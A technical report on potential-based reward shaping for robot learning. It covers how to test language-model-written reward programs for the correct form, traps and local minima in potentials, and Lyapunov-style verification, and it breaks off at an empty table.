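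The rule also applies to time limits. If an episode stops after 500 steps, the state at step 500 counts as an end state and needs a potential of 0, though the same state can keep its usual potential when an episode passes through it earlier. This assumes that the learner counts no reward after the cut-off. Some training code instead estimates the reward the robot would have received if the episode had continued, and in that case the state at the cut-off should keep its usual potential.

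Whether a constant bonus on every step is harmless also depends on how the task ends. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 is potential-based shaping with Φ = −10 everywhere, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal in a task that never ends. In a task that ends on success, Φ has to be 0 at the end, so the bonus on the last step would have to be 10. A program that gives only 0.1 on that step favours long episodes.

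*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that the program and the learner must also use the same discount factor. Programmers often reward plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which omits the factor γ and so matches the theorem only if γ = 1. Suppose a gripper waits beside a handle at a potential of 20, and finishing the task earns 10 points and ends the episode at a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99 and the correct form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), waiting loses 0.2 points per step, for a discounted total of 20 if the gripper waits forever. Finishing now loses 20 and earns 10, so it is better than waiting by 10 points, which is the task reward. With plain progress, waiting loses nothing and finishing still has a net loss of 10, so the best policy is to wait forever.

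### Potentials that change during training

In many systems the potential changes while the robot learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the theorem survives this if the program uses each state's potential at the time the robot was there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the robot arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrived in s′. The proof is the same telescoping sum, since each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted, at the same value, on departure. The result holds even if the potential never stabilises, as Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random potentials.

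A program that uses the latest potential for both terms breaks the cancellation. Suppose a state's potential falls from 10 to 9 while the robot is in it. The robot gained 10 on arrival but loses only 9 on departure, for a net gain of 1. A potential that falls with each visit would reward the robot for visiting states whose potential is about to drop.

The same error can occur with a replay buffer, a store of past steps on which many learners train repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the code recomputes the arrival term with a newer potential but leaves the departure term unchanged, the terms no longer cancel when summed, and the theorem does not apply. If it recomputes both terms with the current potential, the rewards have the correct form for a fixed potential, but the learner faces a slightly different problem after every update. Neither difficulty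 arises when a language model rewrites the potential only between complete training runs, because the potential is fixed within each run.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on the potential's inputs. If the potential depends on the training step, or on a running summary such as visit counts, the theorem holds for a larger state that includes this information. If it depends on the learner's value estimates, stored data or current policy, the larger state must also include the learner's internal state. Bahrpeyma warns that a result for this larger process does not imply that the original task keeps its optimal policies. With correct pairing, the terms still cancel along each path, but the remaining constant depends on the learner's past. Bahrpeyma also lists a 2015 method for turning advice into changing potentials. It was originally claimed to have policy invariance, but later work showed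 that claim to be wrong.

Memory within an episode is easier to deal with. The reward functions of Wang and colleagues use it to give the bonus for a key only once. A one-time bonus can still change the optimum. Suppose the task reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and a robot can reach the goal in 10 steps without the key or in 30 steps with it, picking it up at step 15. Without shaping, the routes are worth 0.91 and 0.75. With a bonus of 0.5 for the key, the longer route is worth 1.18 and becomes optimal. If the programmer instead treats "has the key" as part of the state and gives it a potential of 0.5, the robot receives about 0.5 when it picks up the key, loses 0.005 on each step while it carries the key, and loses 0.5 on the last step, where the potential has to be 0. After discounting, these amounts cancel, so the short route stays optimal.

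### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics, where a force field is *conservative* if the work it does on a moving body depends only on where the body starts and ends. Any field that is the slope of a potential is conservative, including Khatib's field of attraction and repulsion. A wind that blows in a circle is not conservative, because a body can gain energy on every lap.

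Jenner and colleagues made this comparison mathematical. They treat states as points in a network and possible moves as arrows between them, and define the gradient of Φ along an arrow from s to s′ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based shaping term. The return of a path replaces the work done along it. A shaping term is conservative if all infinite paths from the same starting state collect the same discounted total. They proved that, for γ below 1, the conservative shaping terms are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. Randløv and Alstrøm's reward is not conservative and corresponds to the circular wind in the comparison.

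A tester can check a program without knowing its potential, by looking for two paths that should collect the same total shaping reward but do not.

### Testing a reward program

Reading the code is the cheapest test, and it can be conclusive. In a correct program:

- one function computes Φ from the state alone, and the program applies it to both the current and the next state;
- γ has the same value as in the learner;
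- Φ is bounded, and 0 where an episode ends;
- nothing clips the difference afterwards.

A penalty on large actions depends on the action, so it cannot be part of Φ. If the designer wants small movements, the penalty belongs in the task reward.

Clipping a shaping reward can destroy the potential-based form that the theorem requires. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) have a language model write shaping programs for teams of agents in the cooking game Overcooked-AI. Before training, they check that each program has the right inputs and outputs, is deterministic, clips its output to a fixed range and tolerates missing data. They call these checks a formal validity envelope, but none of them tests for the potential-based form. Suppose Φ is the height of a block in centimetres and the program clips every shaping reward to between −1 and 1.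 Leaving discounting aside, an arm that lifts the block 1 centimetre per step for five steps earns 5 points. If the block then drops back in a single step, the arm loses 1 point instead of 5, so it gains 4 points each time it lifts and drops the block. Clipping Φ itself would avoid this problem because the shaping reward would still be potential-based.

When the code is too tangled to read, a tester can drive the robot around closed loops in simulation and add up the shaping term. For a loop of n steps from s back to s, the potential-based form requires a discounted sum of

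−(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s)

Under potential-based shaping, the discounted sum of shaping rewards around an n-step loop from s back to s is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s). This sum is zero only if γ = 1 or Φ(s) = 0, so a test that requires every loop to sum to zero would reject correct programs. When γ < 1, the proper test is to divide each loop's sum by −(1 − γⁿ) and check that all loops from s give the same number, which is Φ(s).

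If the robot can stand still, each state has a one-step loop, and the tester can calculate the potential from the shaping reward for standing still. Take a shaping term of minus 0.4 times the distance to a handle in metres, like the nearness term in the cabinet-door program that GPT-4 wrote for Xie and colleagues, with γ = 0.95. Standing still half a metre away gives −0.2, which would require Φ = 4. Standing still at 0.4 metres gives −0.16, which would require Φ = 3.2. Moving from the farther point to the nearer one should then give 0.95 × 3.2 − 4 = −0.96. The term gives −0.16 instead, so it does not have the potential-based form.

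Jenner and colleagues use an even more local comparison, called a *diamond*, which consists of two two-step paths with the same start and the same end. Under potential-based shaping, both paths collect the same discounted sum. They also proved that if the sums match in every diamond, the reward is potential-based shaping, provided that any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one step later. A robot that can undo every move in one step meets this condition, since both moves can lead straight back, but a robot that can knock a glass off a table does not. If two choices never lead back to a common state, no loop or diamond can be used to compare them, and a program can favour one of them without failing a test.

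### Fitting a potential

A tester can record the shaping term F for many steps and find the function Φ that minimizes the squared differences between F and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), instead of checking loops one at a time. The differences that remain are the *residual*. Jenner and colleagues proved that, on a finite network, every reward function splits in exactly one way into the gradient of a potential and a residual that no potential can reduce further. A program has the potential-based form if the residual is zero.

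The residual also shows what is wrong with the shaping. In the Toronto example, the faulty shaping gives 3 points for a step forward and 0 for a step back. The best-fitting potential rises by 1.5 per cell and leaves a residual of 1.5 on every step in either direction. The program is therefore a sound progress reward plus a bonus of 1.5 for any step. Since the penalty for a step is only 1 point, the agent gains reward by moving back and forth.

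A small residual may be acceptable. If it is at most ε at every step, it changes the return of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ), so a policy that is optimal under the shaped reward has a task return within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the best. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the possible loss is 0.2, which is large if the reward for success is 1. The bound also requires the potential to meet the conditions at end states, and the tester must impose these when fitting Φ. Otherwise, in a task where no two paths ever meet again, the tester can start from any value of Φ and solve for the next one at each step, so some potential always fits perfectly, however bad the program is. That potential may grow without limit or have the wrong value at the end.

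Sampled tests can disprove that a reward program is potential-based, since one loop with the wrong sum is enough to reject it, but they cannot prove that it is. Even if a thousand loops have the correct sum, the program may behave differently in states that nobody sampled. For example, it can contain a branch that runs only when the gripper touches a particular edge or the joint speed falls below a threshold. Missing such a branch is a bigger problem here than in ordinary software testing, because a learner searches for high reward and may find the branch.

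Some faults are spread over so many steps that local tests barely detect them. For example, a program might give 1 point for each clockwise step around a ring-shaped corridor with a post in the middle, and −1 for each anticlockwise step. With γ = 0.99, a step clockwise and back sums to 0.01, and a step anticlockwise and back sums to −0.01. A diamond test finds a difference of only 0.02, which a tester might put down to rounding or noise, but a robot that circles clockwise forever collects a discounted total of 100 points. Fitting has the same weakness if the samples come from one side of the post. Over a stretch of ten cells, the program looks like an ordinary reward for progress, and a good fit leaves a residual of less than 0.05. Samples from the whole ring leave a residual of 1 on every step. Long loops around obstacles are therefore worth testing separately.

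### Adding to the task reward and replacing it

The theorem compares a reward with shaping to one without it. If a language model's program is the only reward, there is nothing to compare it with. Bahrpeyma puts such programs in a separate class, reward replacement, and notes that invariance is undefined for them unless an explicit construction relates the program to the task reward. The cabinet-door program belongs to this class. The program alone determines its optimum, so no shaping theorem can show that the door is open at that optimum.

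The theorem can still be of some use if someone has written a separate success check, as researchers usually do to measure results. A tester can treat that check as the task reward, subtract it from the program's output and test whether the difference has the form the theorem requires. A program that adds up nearness, stillness and angle terms at every step will almost certainly fail this test, for the same reason the nearness term failed above.

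A potential-based reward written by the language model would not help if used alone. If Φ meets all the conditions, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so opening the door earns no more than doing nothing. Plain progress rewards do train robots without a task reward, but only because they break the condition on end states. With γ = 1, their return is Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so Φ defines the task. If Φ is highest next to a closed door, hovering there is optimal.

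Urgun and Gungor's system keeps each agent's sparse task reward and adds the program's output, multiplied by a constant λ. Scaling a potential-based term by λ leaves it potential-based, with potential λΦ. Urgun and Gungor write that the sparse term "preserves the intended task objective". This is true when they choose between programs, because they train a policy with each candidate and keep the program whose policy earns the highest sparse return. But the agents train on the combined reward, where a large enough extra term can still make another policy optimal. Choosing by sparse return filters out programs that failed in training, but it does not show that the winning program's optimum is the intended one.

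The theorem's guarantee is weaker when there are several agents. Potential-based shaping then preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. A game can have several equilibria, some much worse than others, and Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can change which one the agents reach.

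## A worked comparison of the two guarantees

A reward can satisfy the shaping theorem and still contain a trap, and a designer can turn a potential without traps into a reward with the wrong optimum. The following example shows both problems. A robot starts at the bottom of a pocket formed by a U-shaped wall. The goal is 10 units away in a straight line through the wall. To reach it, the robot must back out until it is 13 units from the goal and then go around the wall. For simplicity, suppose each step changes the distance to the goal by one unit, so the trip takes 3 steps away from the goal and 13 steps towards it. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise.

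### A trap that leaves the optimum unchanged

Let Φ be minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and let γ = 0.99. At the bottom of the pocket, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) has these values:

| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 − 0.99 × 10 | +0.10 |
| Step closer | 10 − 0.99 × 9 | +1.09 |
| Step back | 10 − 0.99 × 11 | −0.89 |

The wall blocks the step closer to the goal, so the bottom of the pocket is a local optimum of the potential. A robot that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward stays there forever.

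Staying forever earns a discounted total of 0.10/0.01 = 10. A robot that leaves loses 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 on the way out, then earns 1.12 on its first step towards the goal and slightly less on each later step, down to 1.00 on the last. The discounted sum of those rewards is also 10, because the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy. The two policies therefore differ only in the task reward. The robot that leaves earns it on the sixteenth step, when its discounted value is 0.86, so leaving is worth 10.86 and staying is worth 10. Leaving is the optimal policy, as intended, although the trap remains.

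Training logs can give the opposite impression because they often show undiscounted rewards. Over 1,000 steps, the log shows 100 points for the idle robot and about 12 for a robot that reaches the goal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) calculates the same effect for agents in small grid worlds, using potentials scaled to −1 at the start. An agent that stays at its starting distance until the 324-step time limit collects 3.24 points from this effect, and one that finishes in 20 steps collects about 0.1.

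### A trap-free potential that changes the optimum

We can instead measure distance as n, the number of steps left on the shortest open path. It is 16 at the bottom of the pocket, 15 after one step back and 0 at the goal. Every state except the goal has a step that lowers n, so a potential that rises as n falls has no traps.

Suppose a designer converts n into a nearness score, 1 − n/16, and gives the robot that score as its reward at every step. One step from the goal the score is 0.94, so a robot that waits there forever collects about 94 points. Finishing gives it 1 for the score at the goal plus 1 for the task, and then the episode ends. Waiting is better unless the task reward is above about 93. A robot that just climbed the same potential would go straight to the goal.

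A reward of −n at every step removes the incentive to wait but creates an incentive to end the episode early. The robot loses about 115 points, after discounting, on the trip from the pocket to the goal. If there is a stairwell one step away and a fall ends the episode, the robot loses at most 17 points by falling, so its best policy is to fall.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the one-sided progress bonus from the bicycle experiments, and no agent learned the task in any of 20 training runs. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever earns a discounted total of about 2, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

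### The optimal value as a potential

The two guarantees coincide when the potential Φ equals the optimal value V*, where V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s under the task reward. In the pocket world, V* is 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 just before the goal and 0.860 at the bottom of the pocket. Potential-based shaping lowers the optimal value of each state by Φ(s), an identity that *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) also gives for action values. So if Φ = V*, the shaped optimal value is zero everywhere.

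The immediate reward for an action, including shaping, is then

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

This is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. At the bottom of the pocket, stepping back earns 0 and staying earns −0.0086, so a robot that looks only one step ahead leaves. (When outcomes are random, this holds for the average reward.)

Planning researchers also arrived at the same function. In *Navigation functions*, LaValle (2020) defines a navigation function for discrete states, without requiring smoothness or round obstacles. It must be 0 at the goal and infinite exactly where the goal is out of reach. From every other state, at least one action must lead to a state with a lower value, which rules out local minima away from the goal. The optimal cost-to-go, which is the lowest possible cost of getting from a state to the goal, satisfies all three conditions, and LaValle calls it the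 optimal navigation function. In *Computing navigation functions*, LaValle (2020) obtains it by running Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm backwards from the goal.

If each step costs 1, the cost-to-go in the pocket world is n. Since V* = 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, V* and −n rank the states in the same order.

A potential does not have to equal V* to get a one-step robot out of the pocket. With Φ = −n, staying earns 0.16 and stepping back earns 1.15, a much wider margin than V* gives. Any potential with an improving step from every state works in this world, although the robot may take a longer route than necessary. Anyone using such a function for shaping first needs to replace its infinite values with finite ones.

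### A two-part certificate

A certificate that rules out both changed optima and traps needs two conditions on the same potential:

- **Form:** the shaping term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the learner's own γ and a bounded Φ that is 0 wherever an episode ends.
- **Progress:** from every non-goal state in a stated region, some action raises Φ by at least a fixed amount δ and leads either to the goal or to another state in the region.

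The form condition preserves the set of optimal policies. The progress condition gives a route to the goal, since a robot that gains at least δ in Φ per step arrives within (highest Φ − lowest Φ)/δ steps. In the pocket world with Φ = −n, that is 16 steps. The minimum gain matters in continuous spaces, where a robot could otherwise make ever smaller gains and never arrive. If actions have random outcomes, an average gain of at least δ per step gives the same limit on the expected number of steps, provided every outcome stays in the region or reaches the goal.

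The form condition sets Φ to 0 at every end state, including failures. If Φ is negative elsewhere, falling down the stairwell raises it to 0, and a checker that overlooks the restriction on where the improving action leads would count the fall as progress. The fall can also mislead a learner, because with Φ = −n it earns 16 points at once, compared with 1.15 for stepping back. Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe the same problem in a grid world with a strip of lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns about +0.5 under their straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Dying is never optimal, because the shaping total is the same either way and only the goal has a task reward, but the straight-line potential caused more than twice as many deaths early in training.

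Positive potentials avoid this, but they add a penalty for entering the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a range of potentials that gives the right incentive at both kinds of ending. If the learner's estimates start at 0 and the task gives a reward only at the goal, Φ should lie between 0 and that reward. In the pocket world, Φ = 1 − n/17 stays in that range. Each step along the shortest path then gives a reward between 0.048 and 0.059, counting the task reward on the last step, while staying, turning back or falling gives a negative reward.

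The progress check should compare values of Φ rather than rely on the sign of the shaping reward, which Müller and Kudenko show is wrong for some small moves when the potential is continuous. With the straight-line potential, a robot at distance 10 that retreats by 0.05 units still earns a shaping reward of +0.05. A real robot that receives many commands per second takes steps of about this relative size.

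Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build their machine-written rewards to meet the form condition. The programs omit the discount correction and may penalize stagnation. The progress condition is harder to check because it applies to every state in the region. On a grid, the method in LaValle's *Wavefront propagation algorithms* computes the cost-to-go in time proportional to the number of reachable cells, but that number grows very quickly with each extra joint.

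Training a robot can still be useful after finding a potential that already leads to the goal, even though LaValle treats such a potential and a plan as interchangeable. The potential may depend on information that the robot will not have later. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials, for example, use the full map during training, while the agent sees only a small square of cells around itself and has to learn to act from that view. Training can also find a faster route than the one the potential gives.

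### Whether a learner gets out of the trap anyway

The main objection to the progress condition is that reinforcement learners explore and look ahead, so a trap that stops a slope-follower may not stop them. The pocket example partly supports this. A learner that adds up shaping rewards over the next k steps gets 10 − 0.99ᵏ × (distance after k steps), so it prefers to leave if k steps can bring it closer than 10 units. The robot needs three steps to back out and three more to return to distance 10, so the learner must look at least seven steps ahead to prefer leaving.

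Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call this number the *reward horizon*: roughly, how many decisions ahead a learner must look for the rewards to identify the best next action. They analyse a simple algorithm that tries every plan within the horizon. If the robot has four possible moves and its actions have predictable results, the number of plans from the bottom of the pocket is:

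| Reward | Reward horizon | Plans to try |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 16 | 4.3 billion |
| With straight-line shaping | 7 | 16,384 |
| With shortest-path shaping | 1 | 4 |

By this measure, even a potential with a trap makes the task far easier than the task reward alone does, but the difficulty rises steeply with the trap's depth. If the robot has to retreat m steps, the horizon under straight-line shaping is 2m + 1, so a retreat of 10 steps means about 4.4 trillion plans. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns more generally that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily without changing the optimum.

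Laud and DeJong also tested the effect of the horizon with an ordinary learner on a simulated two-legged walker. They delayed a shaping reward that worked well by giving its average at intervals. The walker needed 1,400 episodes to first average 11 metres when it received the reward at every action, 2,700 when it received it every 5 actions and 4,500 when it received it every 15. Without shaping it needed 7,000. Learning took longer as the horizon grew, but the increase was much milder than the exponential growth in their bound. The delayed signal was also still accurate, whereas the signal in the pocket points the wrong way.

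Ordinary learners repeat what has brought reward so far rather than trying all plans equally often, and in the pocket, staying brings reward first. A learner that keeps a table of estimates can recover from this. With enough experience inside the pocket, it finds that staying is worth 10 and that stepping back and then returning is also worth 10. It then no longer prefers to stay, but it also has no reason to go further out until it has reached the goal.

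Even after the agent has found the goal, leaving at once is worth only 0.0086 more than waiting one step. Littman (2022) recommends rewards that make this difference, the *action gap*, as large as possible. Potential-based shaping cannot widen the gap, because it subtracts the same Φ(s) from the long-run value of every action in a state.

Experiments with neural networks show how often learners stay stuck. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a reward based on the distance to the goal at the end of each episode. Reaching the goal was the best outcome and waiting earned no per-step reward, but the agents never reached the goal in either a maze or a U-shaped course for a simulated four-legged robot. In this report's terms, these were training stalls that began with a trap. Trott and colleagues got the agents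 out by running attempts in pairs and rewarding any attempt that missed the goal for ending far from where the other ended.

Their reward was not potential-based, so the results do not directly test the shaping theorem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potential-based rewards by training PPO agents on 9-by-9 grids where a line of lava with one gap separates the start from the goal. They compared a straight-line potential, which has a trap beside the lava for most positions of the gap, with a shortest-path potential. With ten runs per condition, the shortest-path potential led to faster learning than the task reward alone, but the straight-line potential made no detectable difference. Both shaping rewards had the potential-based form and therefore preserved the optimum, so the form condition cannot explain the difference in results. Traps are a plausible explanation, although the two potentials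 also differ elsewhere on the grid.

A broader comparison also suggests that learners look ahead only a limited distance. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures a task's effective horizon, which is how much exhaustive search the task needs if the agent acts randomly afterwards. On 155 deterministic tasks, the effective horizon closely tracked how well PPO performed. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) summarises this finding by saying that deep RL rarely works when the effective horizon is long.

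### Learners that use the potential differently

An accurate potential is most useful to a learner designed to rely on it. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proved that an approximate value function can reduce the number of states a learner must explore. Its algorithm uses the approximation to scale exploration bonuses and cap value estimates, rather than adding a potential-based term to the reward. The learner stops trying an action once the cap shows that another is better. In simulated mazes, the method helped a great deal when half the maze led nowhere, but much less when the maze was a single corridor. Moderate errors in the approximation did little harm, but very large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

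A straight-line estimate would not help this algorithm rule out the pocket. It puts the bottom of the pocket 10 steps from the goal when the true distance is 16, so the pocket looks better than it is and the learner still has to search it. Gupta and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to want accurate potentials, and it gives little support to the idea that exploration makes inaccurate ones harmless.

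Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even Φ = V* may not speed up a standard learner. One-step choices would be enough, but the learner still estimates long-term consequences. They shorten the learner's horizon by multiplying the discount factor by a number λ between 0 and 1, and they add (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) to the task reward. They raise λ as training proceeds, and λ = 1 gives the original task.

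Shortening the horizon makes traps more dangerous. At λ = 0.5 with the straight-line potential, staying in the pocket is worth −9.8 and leaving is worth −11.3, so staying becomes optimal. With the shortest-path potential, staying is worth −15.7 and leaving is worth −13.7, so leaving is better. A designer who shortens the horizon to speed up training therefore has a practical reason to check the progress condition.

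### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding a constant c to Φ at every state except end states does not move the optimum or the traps. It lowers the reward on every ordinary step by (1 − γ)c and on the last step by c. In the pocket, c = 20 changes the reward for staying from +0.10 to −0.10 and for stepping back from −0.89 to −1.09. Staying is now penalized, but stepping back still earns 0.99 less.

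Müller and Kudenko found that such shifts can determine whether training succeeds. They first tested Q-learning, which estimates the return for each action in each state, in a grid world with a reward only at the goal and a potential that measured the distance to the goal perfectly. They tried several shifts with three starting values for the estimates. Agents reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting value. Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting estimates explains why the two have to match.

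They then trained neural networks on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole and earns 1 point per step, shifts that raised the per-step reward kept performance close to zero, while the networks learned faster with the other shifts than with no shaping. In Mountain Car, where a car loses 1 point per step until it gets up a hill, the networks solved the task reliably only with no shift or with a shift that added 1 point per step, which cancelled the loss. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 point per step means lowering the potential by 100.

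A shift can also create a new incentive to reach the end of an episode. In a version of the grid world with a penalty of 1 per step, the shift that offset the penalty made the potentials strongly negative, so any ending, including running out of time, earned a large reward. Some agents learned to go back and forth at the spot where time had run out before.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a shift to fix a different failure. On a grid with an ordinary wall instead of lava, some agents with a 5-by-5 view and the shortest-path potential moved in loops and never learned the task. The shift penalized standing still, but it did not fix this. The potential counts cells but not turns, so an agent facing the wrong way has no single action that raises it, and strictly speaking the progress condition fails there. Counting actions instead of cells would fix that problem, but it would not help an agent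 distinguish two places that look the same in its small view and require different moves.

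## Computer checks of a given potential and how far they scale

Someone testing a machine-written reward has to work with the formula they are given, and can't choose one to suit the proof as the builder of a navigation function can. A computer can test the progress condition of the two-part certificate in three ways.

| Job | Meaning of a pass | Meaning of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerate every state of a finite model | The property holds throughout the model | The computer has found a state that violates it |
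| Prove the property over a continuous region | The property holds at every point, if the equations of motion are right | Either a state violates it, or the method was too weak or too slow |
| Search for counterexamples | The search found no violation, and one may still exist | The computer has found a state that violates it |

### Enumeration and the grid count

For each state in a finite model, the computer evaluates Φ there and at every state one move away, then checks that some move raises Φ enough. The work is proportional to the number of possible moves. For a small grid world, the check takes a fraction of a second and gives a definite answer.

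A robot arm that handles a loose object has too many states to check cell by cell on a grid. An arm with seven joints needs seven numbers for its pose, and the object needs three for its position and three for its orientation. With 10 cells per dimension, the 13-dimensional grid has 10¹³ cells. Storing Φ at one byte per cell takes 10 terabytes, and checking the cells at a billion per second takes almost three hours.

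That is feasible, but the grid is too coarse for most tasks. If a joint turns through 300 degrees, each cell covers 30 degrees, and turning the shoulder of a one-metre arm by that much moves the gripper about half a metre. The same cell can therefore include positions with the gripper at a drawer handle and positions with it nowhere near. Using 100 cells per dimension raises the count to 10²⁶, which would take the same computer about three billion years to check. Including velocities doubles the number of dimensions, so even the coarse grid would then have 10²⁶ cells and take as long.

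A grid check also leaves the states between grid points untested. To cover them, the tester needs a bound on how fast the best available gain in Φ changes with distance. Suppose the gain changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.01 units of a grid point. Then if the gain is at least δ + 0.02 at every grid point, it is at least δ everywhere.

### Why reward code is not smooth

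Such a bound does not exist if the program contains a jump. An if-statement that adds 10 points when a door passes some angle changes the reward by 10 over an arbitrarily small movement. Navigation functions need two continuous derivatives, and common lines of reward code break this requirement in different ways:

- A threshold bonus creates a jump, with flat ground on either side. The bonuses in the *REvolve* door reward, taken alone, give no slope to follow between 0.2 and 1.0 radians.
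- A clipped term such as max(0, distance − 0.05) is flat within 5 centimetres of the target, so every point there is a degenerate critical point.
- The minimum of two distances, for example to the nearer of two handles, has a kink where the distances are equal.

A kink can create a trap that a smooth function would not have. Suppose two fingers are x and y centimetres from a handle, and a program computes Φ = −(x + y) − 2|x − y|, which rewards closeness and penalizes uneven distances. With both fingers 1 centimetre away, Φ is −2. If one finger moves 0.1 centimetres closer, Φ falls to −2.1, and if both do, it rises to −1.8. A robot that moves one finger at a time is therefore trapped, even though Φ rises steeply when both fingers move together. If (x − y)² replaces |x − y|, moving one finger gives −1.92, and the trap disappears. Wherever a smooth function has a non-zero slope, a small enough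 change in some single coordinate improves it.

Some jumps are useful, such as the one in the *HANDFUL* drawer reward that stops the gripper from hovering at the handle. The definition of a trap compares values of Φ without using derivatives, so it still applies to programs with jumps. A checker can treat each branch as a separate case, but 20 independent if-statements can produce about a million combinations.

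### How hard it is to recognise a local minimum

Smooth potentials are not always easy to check either. Murty and Kabadi (1987) proved in *Some NP-Complete Problems in Quadratic and Nonlinear Programming* that deciding whether a given point is a local minimum of a general degree-four polynomial is NP-hard. A method that always solved this problem quickly could also be used to solve a large class of other problems for which no fast method is known.

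The difficulty comes from points where the second derivatives don't determine whether the point is a local minimum. The polynomial y₁⁴ − 2a·y₁²y₂² + y₂⁴ has such a point at the origin, where the slope and all second derivatives are zero. If a = 1, the polynomial equals (y₁² − y₂²)², which is never negative, so the origin is a local minimum. If a = 1.01, setting both variables to t gives −0.02t⁴, so the origin is not a local minimum. This is easy to see with two variables, but with many variables the number of combinations to consider can grow exponentially. *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function* (2020) recounts that Murty and Kabadi's proof relies on the difficulty of deciding whether a quadratic expression can be negative when none of its variables is negative. In the quartic, the squares y₁² and y₂² correspond to those variables.

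Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) show in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* that deciding whether a polynomial has a critical point is already NP-hard for cubics. However, a computer can test in polynomial time whether a given point is a local minimum of a cubic, and it can search for a local minimum with semidefinite programs, a well-understood kind of convex optimization.

A navigation function avoids part of this problem because its definition rules out degenerate critical points. At a non-degenerate critical point, the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues distinguish a minimum from a saddle, and a computer can find those signs quickly. The tester still has to find every critical point first. Joint limits make the check harder, because testing whether a point is a local minimum is NP-hard even for a quadratic function with linear constraints. These hardness results all describe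 the worst case as the number of variables grows, and a particular potential may be easy to check.

### Lyapunov functions

The closest relative of a navigation function is a *Lyapunov function*, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles at a chosen point. Let the equation ẋ = f(x) describe how the system moves, with the goal at the origin. A function V is a strict Lyapunov function if it is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing along the motion:

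∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x other than the goal

When a robot follows the negative gradient of a navigation function φ, φ changes at the rate −|∇φ|², so it decreases everywhere except at its critical points. A strict Lyapunov function must decrease everywhere except at the goal, so it cannot have saddles. Every obstacle, however, creates at least one saddle in a smooth potential. A strict Lyapunov certificate can therefore cover a region around the goal, but not an entire free space with obstacles.

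The inequality depends on the controller because f includes it. A *control Lyapunov function* requires only that some action lowers V at each state, which is nearly the progress condition with Φ = −V. If the region is closed and bounded and excludes a small ball around the goal, continuity also guarantees the minimum rate of progress.

No general method for finding V is known, but three families of tools can check a candidate, and some also search for one.

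*Sum-of-squares programs* prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². A semidefinite program finds such a decomposition for V and for −∇V·f. Failure to find one is inconclusive, because some polynomials are never negative but have no such decomposition. Some stable systems also have no polynomial Lyapunov function. For example, the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y has the Lyapunov function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² but no polynomial one over the whole plane.

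*SMT solvers* combine logical reasoning with arithmetic to search for a state that violates the inequality. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four answers. "Unsat" means that no violating state exists, which proves the inequality, and "sat" comes with a state that violates it. "Delta-sat" means only that a slightly loosened version of the question has a solution, so it leaves the inequality undecided, as does a timeout.

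*Bound methods* suit functions that are neural networks. They compute an upper limit for ∇V·f over a whole box of states. If the limit is negative, the box is finished; otherwise, the program splits it and tries again. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a network as a Lyapunov function and used an SMT solver to supply counterexamples for further training. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, keep this loop but replace the solver. Their networks are piecewise linear, so the program lists all the pieces and checks each one separately. Within a piece, the slope of V is constant, so only the system's motion, f, needs bounding. At the kinks between pieces, they use the *Dini derivative*, the rate at which V changes in the direction the system moves. The Dini derivative could also handle kinks in a reward program, but not jumps.

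Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking such a network is co-NP-complete. A violating state is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists.

### The largest systems so far

Yarbrough and colleagues report combined running times for learning and checking. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) gives running times for sum-of-squares programs that search for V and prove its properties in one run.

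| System | States | Certified region | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
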